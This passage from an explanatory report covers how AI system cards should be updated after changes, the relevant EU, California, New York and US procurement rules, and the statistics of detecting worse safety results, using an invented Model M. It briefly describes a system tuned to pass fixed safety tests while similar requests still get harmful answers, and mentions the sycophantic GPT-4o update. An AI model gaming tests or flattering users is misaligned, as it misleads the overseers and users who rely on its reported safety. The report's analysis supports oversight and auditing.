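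Abraham and Bucknall respond by proposing a safe harbour, a rule that would protect people who test a service in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a fixed period. They point to similar protections in copyright law and financial regulation, and for whistleblowers.

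If the safe harbour strictly banned commercial purposes, it could exclude paid auditors and companies checking a product they have bought, who have the most reason to compare a service with its card. The notice period should start when the test ends, because notice before a test would let the provider prepare for it. The safe harbour would protect only the right to test, and would not oblige a provider to return log probabilities, accept one-token requests or keep an old snapshot available for comparison.

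## Deciding when a change calls for a new evaluation and a new card

A developer that replaces a filter or rewrites a system prompt has to decide how much of its earlier evaluation still applies. It could add a line to a public log, rerun some of the tests, or repeat the whole evaluation and issue a new card. Repeating everything after each small edit would be too expensive, but doing nothing leaves customers with scores for a system that no longer exists. Laws in Europe and the United States require new documents after some changes, but they leave the developer to judge which changes are big enough.

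### Three triggers

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers to replace terms such as "material change", which regulators rarely connect to any measurable behaviour.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider then has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A shift beyond a set threshold on a group of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full evaluation |
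| Behavioural drift | A shift beyond a set threshold in the answers to a large set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component change | A new system prompt, classifier, document search, routing rule, tool, reasoning budget or tokenizer | Log the change publicly within a fixed time |

One way to measure drift is to turn each answer into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and check whether the embeddings as a group have shifted. Another is to count how often the answers follow a required format. Like the tests that customers can run, these methods can detect a change but can't show whether it made the system more harmful.

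Each trigger catches something the others miss. The component trigger needs no testing, but it covers only changes the provider knows about. A drift test might also catch unnoticed faults, such as the one that made Claude Code forgetful.

Under this proposal, however, a new system prompt leads only to a log entry, and the capability trigger can fire only if someone runs the safety tests on the new version. A provider could log the prompt, run no tests and never learn that harmful answers had doubled. The drift test might also miss the increase, because answers to ordinary questions could stay the same. It would be safer if every logged change also started the tests whose results it could affect.

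The thresholds are also hard to set. Abraham and Bucknall describe theirs as illustrative and leave open which behaviours matter. A threshold of five percentage points might suit a coding benchmark, but it would miss a 2.6-fold rise in harmful answers from 1.2% to 3.1%. The provider should compare each new version with the one described in the published card, not only with the previous version. Otherwise, five updates that each add half a point would take Model M, the invented release, from 1.2% to 3.7% without triggering a one-point threshold.

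### Optimising for the test

Any fixed threshold gives providers a reason to optimise for the tests behind it. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes unreliable once people make it their target. Abraham and Bucknall concede that a provider could do well on the reference prompts while its system changed in other ways.

This can happen without any intent to deceive. Suppose an update to Model M produces harmful answers to 25 test requests that were safe before. The engineers could train the output filter on those 25 requests and the score would recover, but similar requests outside the test might still get harmful answers.

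Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting qualified outsiders test with prompts that the provider hasn't seen. They expect either measure to reduce the problem but not eliminate it. New prompts also make it difficult to compare versions of the system. If the old set produced 12 harmful answers and the new set produces 20, the new prompts may just be harder. The developer can check by running both versions on the new prompts, but only if it has kept the old snapshot and configuration in working order. Outsiders can do the same only if the provider still offers the old version.

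Tests can also miss a problem that nobody has tried to hide. Thresholds probably would not have stopped the sycophantic GPT-4o update, because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy.

Providers are also likely to object to the triggers because thresholds would raise their costs, expose them to more audits and make it harder to change a system quickly. Abraham and Bucknall reply that aviation, medicines and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing and retesting changes. The comparison shows that such rules can work in industries that innovate, but a drug's formula doesn't change several times a month, as an AI system can.

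### Europe's duty to update

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for providers to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Its transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) covers general-purpose models broadly, including those that pose no special risk. Companies that sign the code commit to keeping their model documentation up to date, though not necessarily to making it public, and to giving relevant information to businesses that build the model into their own products.

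The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* has more detailed rules for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations falls into this category. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only five to 15 companies would have these duties, and warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

Before release, these companies give the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why they consider the model's risks acceptable. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold, so each company writes some of its own triggers in advance.

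A company has to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its reasoning. The chapter gives five examples:

- One of the conditions listed in the report has occurred.
- The model's abilities or tendencies, or what it can do in its surroundings, have changed materially, for example through more training, new tools or more computing power per answer.
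- People are using the model in materially different ways, or have built it into different systems.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New developments have cast doubt on the earlier tests, or testing methods have improved materially.

If researchers find that a benchmark quoted in a card is faulty, the developer may need to update the card even though the system hasn't changed.

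If the company changes the model deliberately, it has to finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before the changed model goes on the market. It doesn't have to repeat the parts of the earlier assessment that still apply. If something else makes an update necessary, the company has a "reasonable" time after learning of it to finish both. Once the report is finished, the company has five business days to give it to the AI Office, with a changelog that includes a version number, a date and the reasons for the update. The AI Office can allow up to 15 business days if the company is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report.

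Companies also have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, even if no event triggers an update. A fixed schedule can catch gradual changes that nobody noticed, but it can take safety staff away from testing to write repetitive documents. The chapter reduces this burden by exempting models whose abilities and tendencies haven't changed, models the company will surpass with a more capable one within a month, and models that meet its criteria for being as safe as a reference model.

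The chapter does not define "material" or "materially", although three of the five examples depend on those words. When a company changes its system prompt, part of its Model Report goes out of date, because the report has to include the prompt. But the company has to update the report only if it believes the new prompt has undermined its reasoning about risk, so two companies could make the same edit and reach opposite conclusions about whether an update is required.

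According to Abraham and Bucknall, the Commission's separate guidelines give an indicative amount of computing power above which a modification counts as substantial. This threshold applies mainly to fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and doesn't help with most changes to filters, prompts or routing.

Customers may not see any of these updates. The chapter requires a company to publish a summary of the Model Report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the company can remove sensitive commercial information. A developer could therefore update its report to the AI Office and leave an outdated system card on its website.

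### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report can be part of a system card or model card. The National Law Review lists the reporting requirement among the duties already in effect.

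The law requires less information than most system cards contain. Every frontier developer's report must include contact details, the release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer could comply without publishing its rate of harmful answers to ordinary users.

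The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Each company therefore chooses its own threshold, but readers can see it and find out if the company loosens it. Smaller frontier developers must also report substantial modifications, but the law doesn't require them to publish a framework or explain how they identify these modifications.

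The wording also seems to focus on the model's weights. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with a certain amount of computing power, including any later training. A retrained GPT-4o, if large enough, could plausibly count as a substantially modified version, but GPT-4o with a new system prompt or a weaker output filter probably could not, even if the system's behaviour changed more. The EU's chapter is broader here because its examples include new tools and more computing power per answer.

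A separate rule prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their framework. The rule exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

This rule could affect a generated card if, for example, a script carries over the sentence "A classifier blocks requests about biological weapons" after the developer has removed the classifier. The sentence concerns catastrophic risk, and the developer might find it hard to argue that publishing it without a check was reasonable. Model M's 1.2% would probably fall outside the rule unless the test requests involved catastrophic risks. The text also leaves unclear how the rule applies when a statement was true when published and the developer leaves it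 online after it becomes false.

The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which amends the state's RAISE Act, copies California's publication rule almost word for word, including the option of using a system card and the ban on false statements. It also leaves the definition of "substantially modified" to the large developer's framework. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules under the act, so it may eventually clarify the term.

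The penalties are small for companies of this size. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation in New York and $3 million for later ones, while California's cap is $1 million per violation. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that revenue. The damage to its reputation from a proven false statement may be a stronger deterrent.

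New York's law also doesn't cover companies that only host, license or build on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). So a host that lowers a model's numerical precision doesn't have to publish a report under the act, even though its customers may get different answers from those the developer tested.

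### Regenerating the affected parts

Because the legal thresholds are vague, a developer is better off with a process that runs after every change. It can take little work if it updates only the parts of the card that the change could affect.

The first step is to map each statement in the card to the components it depends on. The evidence links already connect statements to records, and each record specifies a configuration, so a program can build much of this map. Changing Model M's system prompt would have the following effects.

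| Statement in Model M's card (invented) | Depends on | After a new system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and training | Snapshot | Keep |
| 12 of 1,000 single requests got a harmful answer | Snapshot, system prompt, filters, settings, test set, grading model | Rerun the test |
| 1 of 40 longer conversations produced a harmful answer | Snapshot, system prompt, filters, settings, testers' method | Repeat with new attempts |
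| 9 of 40 produced one before the filter update | Draft configuration config-m-000 | Keep as history |
| Intended and prohibited uses | The developer's decision | Have a person check them against the new prompt |

The map can miss a dependency, as it might have with Anthropic's load-balancing change, so the developer should rerun all the tests from time to time, whatever the map shows. The EU's six-month interval is one possible schedule.

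The next step is to turn the new results into a proposed edit to the card that someone has to approve. Tanriverdi, in *LLM-Supported Generation of ML Prototype Cards*, a master's thesis at RWTH Aachen University, designed such a process around pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a software project that colleagues review before it takes effect. The process works as follows:

1. An engineer opens a pull request that changes the code or settings.
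2. A language model reads the project's files and drafts the matching changes to the card, which is a single file stored with the code.
3. Each proposed statement cites the file and line that support it.
4. Reviewers see the old and new text side by side, with a reason for each edit.
5. The card changes only after the reviewers have decided.

A list of proposed edits is easier to review than a regenerated card. If a language model rewrites 200 pages, a reviewer has to find the few sentences whose meaning has changed. Along with the edits, the reviewer should see which statements the program checked and left unchanged, because an outdated sentence that it missed won't appear in the list.

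Tanriverdi limits the language model to evidence in the project's own files. This makes every claim traceable, but the model can't detect changes made elsewhere, such as a threshold that someone adjusts in a filter's control panel or an alias that an outside supplier redirects. Model M's developer could reduce this problem by storing the configuration record with the code and having the servers read their settings from it, so that changing a setting requires a pull request. The thesis's case study on open-source projects suggests that the process exposes gaps in documentation and makes updates easier to review, but a commercial system with confidential red-team records would be a harder test.

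An automatic check can also stop a release. Nirujan and colleagues review systems in which developers write safety and legal requirements as rules that a program can evaluate. The program blocks an update if the model misses a required safety threshold or if nobody can verify its origin, and it can then export the result in a standard format for auditors. For Model M, one rule could block any update that significantly raises the rate of harmful answers, and another could block a card that uses results from an older configuration without labelling them. Many of the published studies in the review propose designs or prototypes, while fewer test them in realistic operation.

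Once the reviewers approve the edits, the developer publishes the new card with a dated list of differences and keeps the old version available.

### Model M gets a new system prompt

In this invented example, customers complain that Model M's answers are too short. On 12 October 2026 the developer writes version 5 of the system prompt, which asks for fuller answers, and saves the new setup as config-m-002. The snapshot and filters stay the same. Before releasing the new prompt, the developer reruns the safety test with the same 1,000 requests, settings and grading model. The number of harmful answers rises from 12 to 31.

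The totals alone hide how many requests changed. The developer can see this by comparing the two answers to each request.

| Model M (invented) | Harmless with the new prompt | Harmful with the new prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless with the old prompt | 963 | 25 | 988 |
| Harmful with the old prompt | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 969 | 31 | 1,000 |

Some of these changes are probably random, because the model runs at temperature 1.0 and can give different answers to the same request. The exact McNemar test checks whether chance could explain the whole pattern. It ignores the 969 requests with the same verdict both times and looks at the 31 that changed, of which 25 got worse and six got better. (It is a coincidence that 31 is also the new number of harmful answers.) If the new prompt made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss.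 The p-value is the chance that 31 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 25 to 6:

p = 2 × (number of ways to choose 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 items from 31) ÷ 2³¹ = 2 × 942,649 ÷ 2,147,483,648 ≈ 0.0009

A split this uneven would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tests, so the system has very probably become worse at handling these requests. To be sure that the prompt is the cause, the developer should rerun the old configuration on the same day as the new one, because a server fault that began after the September test could produce the same result.

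Using the same requests twice makes the test more sensitive. If the developer had treated the results as two separate samples, a standard comparison of 12 in 1,000 with 31 in 1,000 would give a p-value of about 0.003, more than three times as high. A developer that has to use different prompts for each version can calculate how many it needs:

n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

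Here p₁ is the old rate (0.012), p₂ is the new one (0.031) and p̄ is their average (0.0215). The constants correspond to a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The formula gives about 914 prompts per version. Detecting a smaller rise, from 1.2% to 2.0%, would take about 3,900 per version, so a test with 1,000 per version could easily miss it and show "no significant change".

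### False alarms across many tests

Model M's developer compared only one metric, but a large system card may report dozens. If a developer compares 40 metrics at the usual 5% significance threshold after an update that affected none of them, on average two will still appear to have changed (40 × 0.05). If the metrics are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 87%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05 ÷ 40 = 0.00125. This keeps the chance of any false alarm across all 40 metrics to at most 5%. Model M's p-value of 0.0009 is still below this threshold, but the 0.003 from the less sensitive comparison is not.

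The correction makes real problems harder to detect. With separate samples, the developer would need about 1,930 prompts per version instead of 914 to have the same chance of finding Model M's rise. For safety metrics, missing a real increase in harm is usually worse than investigating a false one. The developer could use the 5% threshold to choose which tests to repeat with fresh prompts, and the stricter one to decide whether to report a change as established. Two unnecessary repeats per update would be little extra work. The developer has to set these rules before seeing the results, so that it can't apply the strict threshold to unfavorable changes and the loose one to favorable changes.

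### What Model M's developer does next

Model M's new prompt sets off the component trigger, and the rise in harmful answers would probably set off the capability trigger too. Under Abraham and Bucknall's proposal, the developer would have to repeat the full evaluation. The law is less clear. If Model M were large enough for the Californian law to apply, the developer could argue that a new prompt doesn't substantially modify the model. Under the EU's chapter, the test would be whether the rise materially undermined the developer's earlier reasoning about systemic risk, and that would depend on what the 25 newly harmful answers contained.

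The developer has better options than releasing the prompt as it is. It could go back to version 4, or rewrite the request for fuller answers and test again. It could also tighten the output filter and test it on new requests. If it does release version 5 unchanged, the card needs an entry like this invented one:

> 14 October 2026, card version 1.1. The system prompt changed from version 4 to version 5 (config-m-001 to config-m-002). In the single-request safety test, harmful answers rose from 12 of 1,000 (1.2%, 95% interval 0.7% to 2.1%) to 31 of 1,000 (3.1%, interval 2.2% to 4.4%). Of the same 1,000 requests, 25 newly received a harmful answer and 6 no longer did. Testers have not yet repeated the test of longer conversations, so its result (1 of 40) comes from the earlier configuration.

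The last two sentences keep readers from mistaking the old red-team result for a current one. Repeating that test with another 40 conversations would not be enough to show that the new prompt is no worse. Detecting even a fourfold rise, from 2.5% to 10%, with 80% power would take about 163 conversations per version, so the developer would need more testers or more time.

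## Using cards when buying AI systems

Laws on AI documentation mostly let developers decide which changes call for a new document. A customer who is important enough to the seller can set stricter terms in a contract. The largest customer to try this is the US government. Since December 2025, its agencies have had to request a model card, system card or data card whenever they buy a large language model.

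### What M-26-04 makes agencies ask for

The rule is a 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04). It carries out the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two "Unbiased AI Principles". Truth-seeking requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. Ideological neutrality requires that a model not favour "ideological dogmas" and that its developer not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers.

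Agencies have to request four things from every seller:

- an acceptable use policy, which separates appropriate from inappropriate uses
- model, system or data cards
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, which can be an ordinary email inbox

Agencies collect these documents to check compliance with the two principles, not safety in general. A footnote lets them use the documents more broadly to compare offers, but only if the solicitation includes suitable criteria. An agency that wants to compare offers on harmful answers therefore has to include criteria for them in its solicitation.

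OMB expects cards to summarise training, risks, safeguards and benchmark scores, but it sets no required fields. Agencies don't have to check that a card names the model snapshot being sold or that its numbers are right, so a seller could probably meet the minimum with a card that identifies the model only by an alias.

Agencies can request more if the planned use calls for it, for example when the public will use the system. They can ask about system prompts, the types of output that filters block, red-teaming for bias, changes made to comply with foreign regulations, and the methods and results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics. If the seller didn't develop the model, the agency can ask which classifiers, prompts, filters or further training the seller has added. OMB advises against demanding sensitive technical data such as the model's weights.

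OMB also tells agencies to identify the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment". This gives an agency grounds to end the contract if the seller refuses to correct a violation. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a law firm's alert, warns that sellers could also face liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from companies that obtain public money through false claims. For a large contract, that amount could far exceed the $1 million penalties in the Californian and New York laws. It is much less certain that one wrong score in a card would be enough to make a seller liable.

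The memorandum exempts national security systems, models under free open-source licences, and AI that contractors use incidentally for administration. It expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it, so a contract signed now may outlast it.

Its provision on updates is weak. A footnote tells agencies only to "consider" requiring new disclosures when a seller adds AI features or components, so an agency can decide not to require them. The wording also doesn't clearly cover a seller that removes a filter or points an alias to a new snapshot.

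### How the Energy Department carried it out

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, turns the memorandum into a standard contract clause. The clause requires documentation of the system's abilities, intended uses, limitations and known risks, along with a data card or equivalent, though it doesn't use the terms model card or system card. The contractor must "provide and maintain" these documents throughout the contract at no extra cost.

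The clause goes beyond OMB's minimum in several other ways:

- The contractor must give written notice before making material changes to the model's architecture, training data sources, safety policies or content moderation, if the changes are reasonably likely to affect the accuracy, neutrality or safety of its answers.
- It must check every year that the system still complies, and summarise the results on request.
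- It must describe its red-teaming and its monitoring for drift on request.
- If it has modified another company's model, it must explain on request how the changes should affect the system's behaviour and risks.

If the contractor fails to fix a violation in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or record the failure in the contractor's performance history.

The notice requirement covers safety as well as the two principles, but it doesn't specify how many days' notice the contractor must give, and its list leaves out the system prompt, reasoning effort, routing and numerical precision. It also relies on the contractor to predict which changes will matter, and OpenAI failed to do this with its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

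The letter excludes management and operating contracts, under which companies and universities run most of the department's national laboratories. The department said it excluded them because the policy is difficult to apply to research, and it promised further guidance.

### The General Services Administration's contract terms

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many other agencies use. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause released in March, would have required contractors to supply system cards or equivalent documents on request, in confidence if necessary. Contractors would also have had to make a reasonable effort to run a new model alongside the old one before switching, for 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. That overlap would have given a buyer time to test both versions on the same questions.

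GSA revised the draft in June after criticism from industry and issued the final clause on 28 September 2026. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the contractor must tell the government within seven days about a material change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less accurate. The government may run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors, and can suspend use of the model at any time.

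The March draft gave the contractor seven days to give notice after identifying a change, so users could receive worse answers before the notice arrived. The Energy Department's clause requires notice before a change but doesn't specify how far ahead. A buyer can combine the two by requiring a fixed period of notice for planned changes and setting a short deadline for reporting problems that the seller discovers later.

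According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause overrides any conflicting contractor terms, so a ban on benchmarking in those terms should not stop the government from testing.

GSA's final clause mostly drops the "Unbiased AI Principles". Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) describes the replacement as a single duty to make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity. M-26-04 still directs agencies to put both principles in their contracts, so an agency that relies on GSA's clause may need to add its own term on neutrality.

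The clause took effect on 19 October for new solicitations, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, and contracting officers can add it to existing contracts. It applies only if the language model is a material feature of the purchase and handles government data. GSA planned to start adding it to its catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts on 6 November. For now it is a "class deviation", a policy that GSA can use before it makes a formal rule. GSA could change the clause after the public comments on that rule.

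### Source attributes in health software

US health-software rules went further than M-26-04 by listing the facts that buyers must get. Hospitals and clinics generally buy patient-record systems certified by the federal health department. In January 2024, the department published a rule, HTI-1, that made something close to a model card a condition of certification.

From the start of 2025, if a certified system came with a predictive tool, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, its developer had to give users access to 31 "source attributes". These include the tool's purpose, the uses its developer warns against, the data behind it, its measured performance, any validation on outside data, and the schedule for updates. If some items were missing, such as the outside validation, the software had to indicate this.

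The rule helped less when a hospital added another company's tool to its record system. The record system had to provide a place to enter the attributes, but the hospital itself had to get the information.

In December 2025 the department proposed removing the requirement, in a deregulatory package known as HTI-5. The rule doesn't change until the department makes the proposal final, so a hospital should check whether that has happened before it signs a contract. The hospital could also list the attributes it needs in the contract itself, so that the seller would have to provide them even if the requirement is removed.

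### Tools for comparing cards

A buyer with several offers may want a quick way to compare the sellers' documentation. The *AI Transparency Atlas* scores it automatically. For each topic, a program searches public sources, and three language models then rate the information as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. The majority rating counts. The paper doesn't explain what happens if all three disagree.

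The topics add up to 100 points. Safety evaluation accounts for 25 and critical risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, for 20. Jailbreaks, hallucinations and deception are worth four points each, and red-team results are worth one. The paper reports 23 topics, but its table lists 36.

Scoring 50 models cost less than $3 in total. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, and most providers scored below 60%. Out of 200 points available on each topic, the 50 models together lost 148 on deception (74%), 124 on hallucinations (62%) and 116 on child safety (58%).

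The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, gives a very different picture of xAI. It scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. The average fell from 58 the year before to about 40, but the index had introduced new questions and added companies, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the same companies became more secretive.

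xAI could score about 80% in one system and 14 in the other because they measure different things. The Atlas gives most weight to the topics that a safety-focused card covers. The index also asks about matters such as training data, computing power and how people use the model after release. A buyer worried about copyright in the training data would learn more from the index, and one worried about jailbreaks more from the Atlas.

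Neither score shows whether a card is accurate. The paper on the Atlas reports no comparison with human raters, and its method gives credit for detail regardless of the results a card reports. If the card for Model M, the invented release, reported 31 harmful answers instead of 12 in the same detail, its score would be the same. These tools can help a buyer find missing topics, but a high score is a poor reason to choose a product.

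### Matching the card to the purchase

Suppose that in late September 2026 a city council wants to use Model M to answer residents' questions on its website. All the details are invented. The council first compares Model M's card with its own plans.

| Item | Model M's card | The council's plan | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Snapshot model-m-001 | An alias, "model-m-latest" | The model could change; ask for the snapshot's name |
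| System prompt | Version 4 | Version 4 plus the council's own instructions | Nobody has tested the combination |
| Tools | Web search | Web search and the council's documents | Nobody has tested the document search |
| Language | English | English and Spanish | No results in Spanish |
| Conversations | 1,000 single requests; 40 longer conversations | Mostly several turns | Little evidence |

The council causes two of the gaps itself by adding instructions and documents. Most organisations adapt the systems they buy, so even an accurate, up-to-date card rarely describes exactly what they will use.

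Next, the council should ask for the records behind the few claims that could change its decision. It needs the evaluation record for the 1.2% rate of harmful answers, the red-team finding on longer conversations, the configuration record and the full list of test runs. It probably doesn't need evidence for Model M's mathematics scores. The developer may refuse to hand over the test requests, since publishing them would spoil the test, but it could let a council employee read a sample of the answers under a confidentiality agreement. If it refuses that too, the council should treat the 1.2% as the seller's unverified claim and rely more on its own test.

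The council then needs to test the system as it will run, with its own instructions and documents, and in both languages. A small test can miss harmful answers. If 1.2% of answers are harmful, a test of 100 requests has about a 30% chance of finding none (0.988¹⁰⁰).

Suppose the council tests the system with 1,000 requests of its own and also gets 12 harmful answers. It keeps the requests so it can repeat the test, and agrees with the seller that 20 or more harmful answers in any repeat will trigger an investigation. If the true rate stays at 1.2%, chance alone would trigger an investigation in about 2% of repeats. If the rate rises to 3.1%, as it did when the developer tried its new system prompt in October, about 99% of repeats would trigger one.

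But the first result is only an estimate. If the true rate was 1.6% from the start, an unchanged system would reach the threshold of 20 in about 19% of repeat tests. Reaching it should therefore lead to another test with new requests, not an immediate penalty.

### What to put in the contract

A card on a website isn't automatically part of the contract, and the seller can edit it, so the buyer should attach the version it relied on. The federal terms are useful examples for the other terms.

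| Contract term | What to ask for | Federal model |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | A current card that names the snapshot and configuration, plus all earlier versions | Energy Department: documents maintained throughout the contract |
| Planned changes | Notice, for example 30 days, before a change to any item in the configuration record | Energy Department: advance notice, with no set period |
| Unplanned changes | Notice within seven days of finding a fault or a worse result | GSA's final clause |
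| Overlap | Access to the old and new versions at the same time | GSA's March draft: 30 or 15 days |
| Testing | The right to run the buyer's own tests on the live system | GSA's final clause |
| Routing | A record of which model answered each request | GSA's March draft |
| Remedies | The right to pause use, withhold payment or leave | Energy Department and GSA |

The term on planned changes should refer to the configuration record, not to "material" changes. A seller that changes its servers every day will object to giving 30 days' notice each time. A reasonable compromise is for the seller to give advance notice of new snapshots, system prompts, filters, tools and routing rules, and to log all other changes. The seller also needs an exception that lets it make urgent security fixes first and give notice immediately afterwards.

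The right to test should explicitly cover harmful requests, which the seller's acceptable use policy may forbid. Quick identity tests can help a buyer decide when to repeat the full test.

A small business can't negotiate like the US government and may have to accept standard terms. In that case, its best protections are a fixed snapshot of the model, a saved copy of the card, its own test set and a short contract, so that it can leave soon if it needs to.

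### Resellers without the developer's evidence

Many buyers get a model through a reseller, or as part of another company's software. OMB acknowledges that in these cases the information an agency can get depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate, and tells agencies to take this into account. It doesn't tell them what to do if the developer refuses.

GSA's June draft would have extended the terms to the whole supply chain, including developers and other companies that might have no contract with the government, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). The final clause covers only subcontractors that handle government data. If a reseller downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, the developer never handles the data and so has no duties under the clause. The reseller may then have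 only the developer's public card to offer.

The reseller is still responsible to the government. It must make its "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors, and can use their signed statements as evidence. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that a contractor may depend on the model's provider to learn about changes and security incidents. Its contract with the provider therefore needs to require that information, or the contractor can't reliably give the seven-day notice it promises.

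A buyer dealing with a reseller should separate what the reseller knows first-hand from what it is repeating from the developer. The reseller can vouch for the exact model name it calls, the host, the prompts and filters it has added, and its own test results. It can vouch for the developer's red-teaming only if it has seen the records. A signed statement from the reseller that the developer's card is accurate adds little evidence, but it may let the buyer claim against the reseller if the card is wrong.

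If the reseller doesn't have the evidence for an important claim, the buyer can ask the developer for it, perhaps with the reseller's help, buy from the developer, or test the reseller's version itself. If none of these is possible, the buyer can limit the system to uses where a failure would do little harm, such as drafting text that an employee checks. If the system would answer the public without review, missing evidence on harmful answers is a good reason not to buy it.

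## Using cards in audits

A buyer can ask the seller for a few records, but often has to trust the rest of the card. An auditor, an independent expert who checks a developer's claims, may be able to read the files behind the card, question the staff and rerun the tests. For an auditor, the card is a list of claims to check, not evidence that they are true.

### Checking a sample of claims

The auditor starts by splitting the card into single claims, as a reviewer does before release. An average-length system card has roughly 1,500 claims, too many to check in most audits, so the auditor checks a sample.

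Suppose the card for Model M, the invented release, has 200 claims, ten of them wrong, and the auditor picks 30 at random. The chance that all ten wrong claims are among the 170 that the auditor didn't pick is:

(170 ÷ 200) × (169 ÷ 199) × … × (161 ÷ 191) ≈ 0.19

If 10 of a card's 200 claims are wrong, an auditor who checks 30 at random has about an 81% chance of finding at least one error. Raising that to 95% would take 51 checks. If only two claims were wrong, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 28% of the time.

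An auditor who checks a random sample of 30 of a card's 200 claims and finds no errors can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 18 of the 200 are wrong. If 17 were wrong, a sample of 30 would still contain no errors about 5.6% of the time.

The length of the card makes little difference to the chance of finding an error. If 5% of the claims in a 1,500-claim card were wrong, checking 30 claims would give a 79% chance of finding an error, almost the same as for the short card.

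A random sample of a card's claims is as likely to include a wrong release date as a wrong rate of harmful answers, so the auditor should check every claim behind the main safety conclusions and sample only the others. The auditor should draw the sample after the developer has finalized the text, so that nobody can revise the chosen claims before they are checked.

For each claim, the auditor follows the evidence link to the record, and then to the individual answers behind it. A match between the card and the record shows only that the information was copied correctly. For example, Anthropic's cards wrongly labelled some of Gray Swan's tests "without thinking" because the label in the source was wrong.

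### Rerunning tests

Some claims need a new test. To check Model M's rate of harmful answers, the auditor sends the same 1,000 requests to model-m-001 under config-m-001. The count will probably differ from the card's 12. A result of 19 would not contradict the card, because more than a fifth of the time, two tests of an unchanged system would differ by 7 or more.

A rerun with the same grading model also repeats that model's mistakes. Suppose the grading model misses four harmful answers in the original test. An auditor who reads 100 of the 988 answers marked harmless has only about a 35% chance of seeing any of the four. Reading all 988 at a minute each would take about 16 hours, and most audits could spend that long on a central safety claim.

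The auditor should also use requests that the developer has never seen. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, calls for developers to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test material without consent. It also suggests planting "canary" data in the tests, distinctive text that would later reveal whether a model had trained on it.

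An auditor without the developer's help may not be able to rerun any of the published evaluations. Abraham and Bucknall use a three-part check to decide whether an outsider could rerun one. The evaluation must name the exact version tested, the API must still offer that version, and the document must describe the method well enough to repeat. If any of these is missing, the auditor can test the current system but can't tell whether a different result means that the card was wrong.

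### Finding results that the card leaves out

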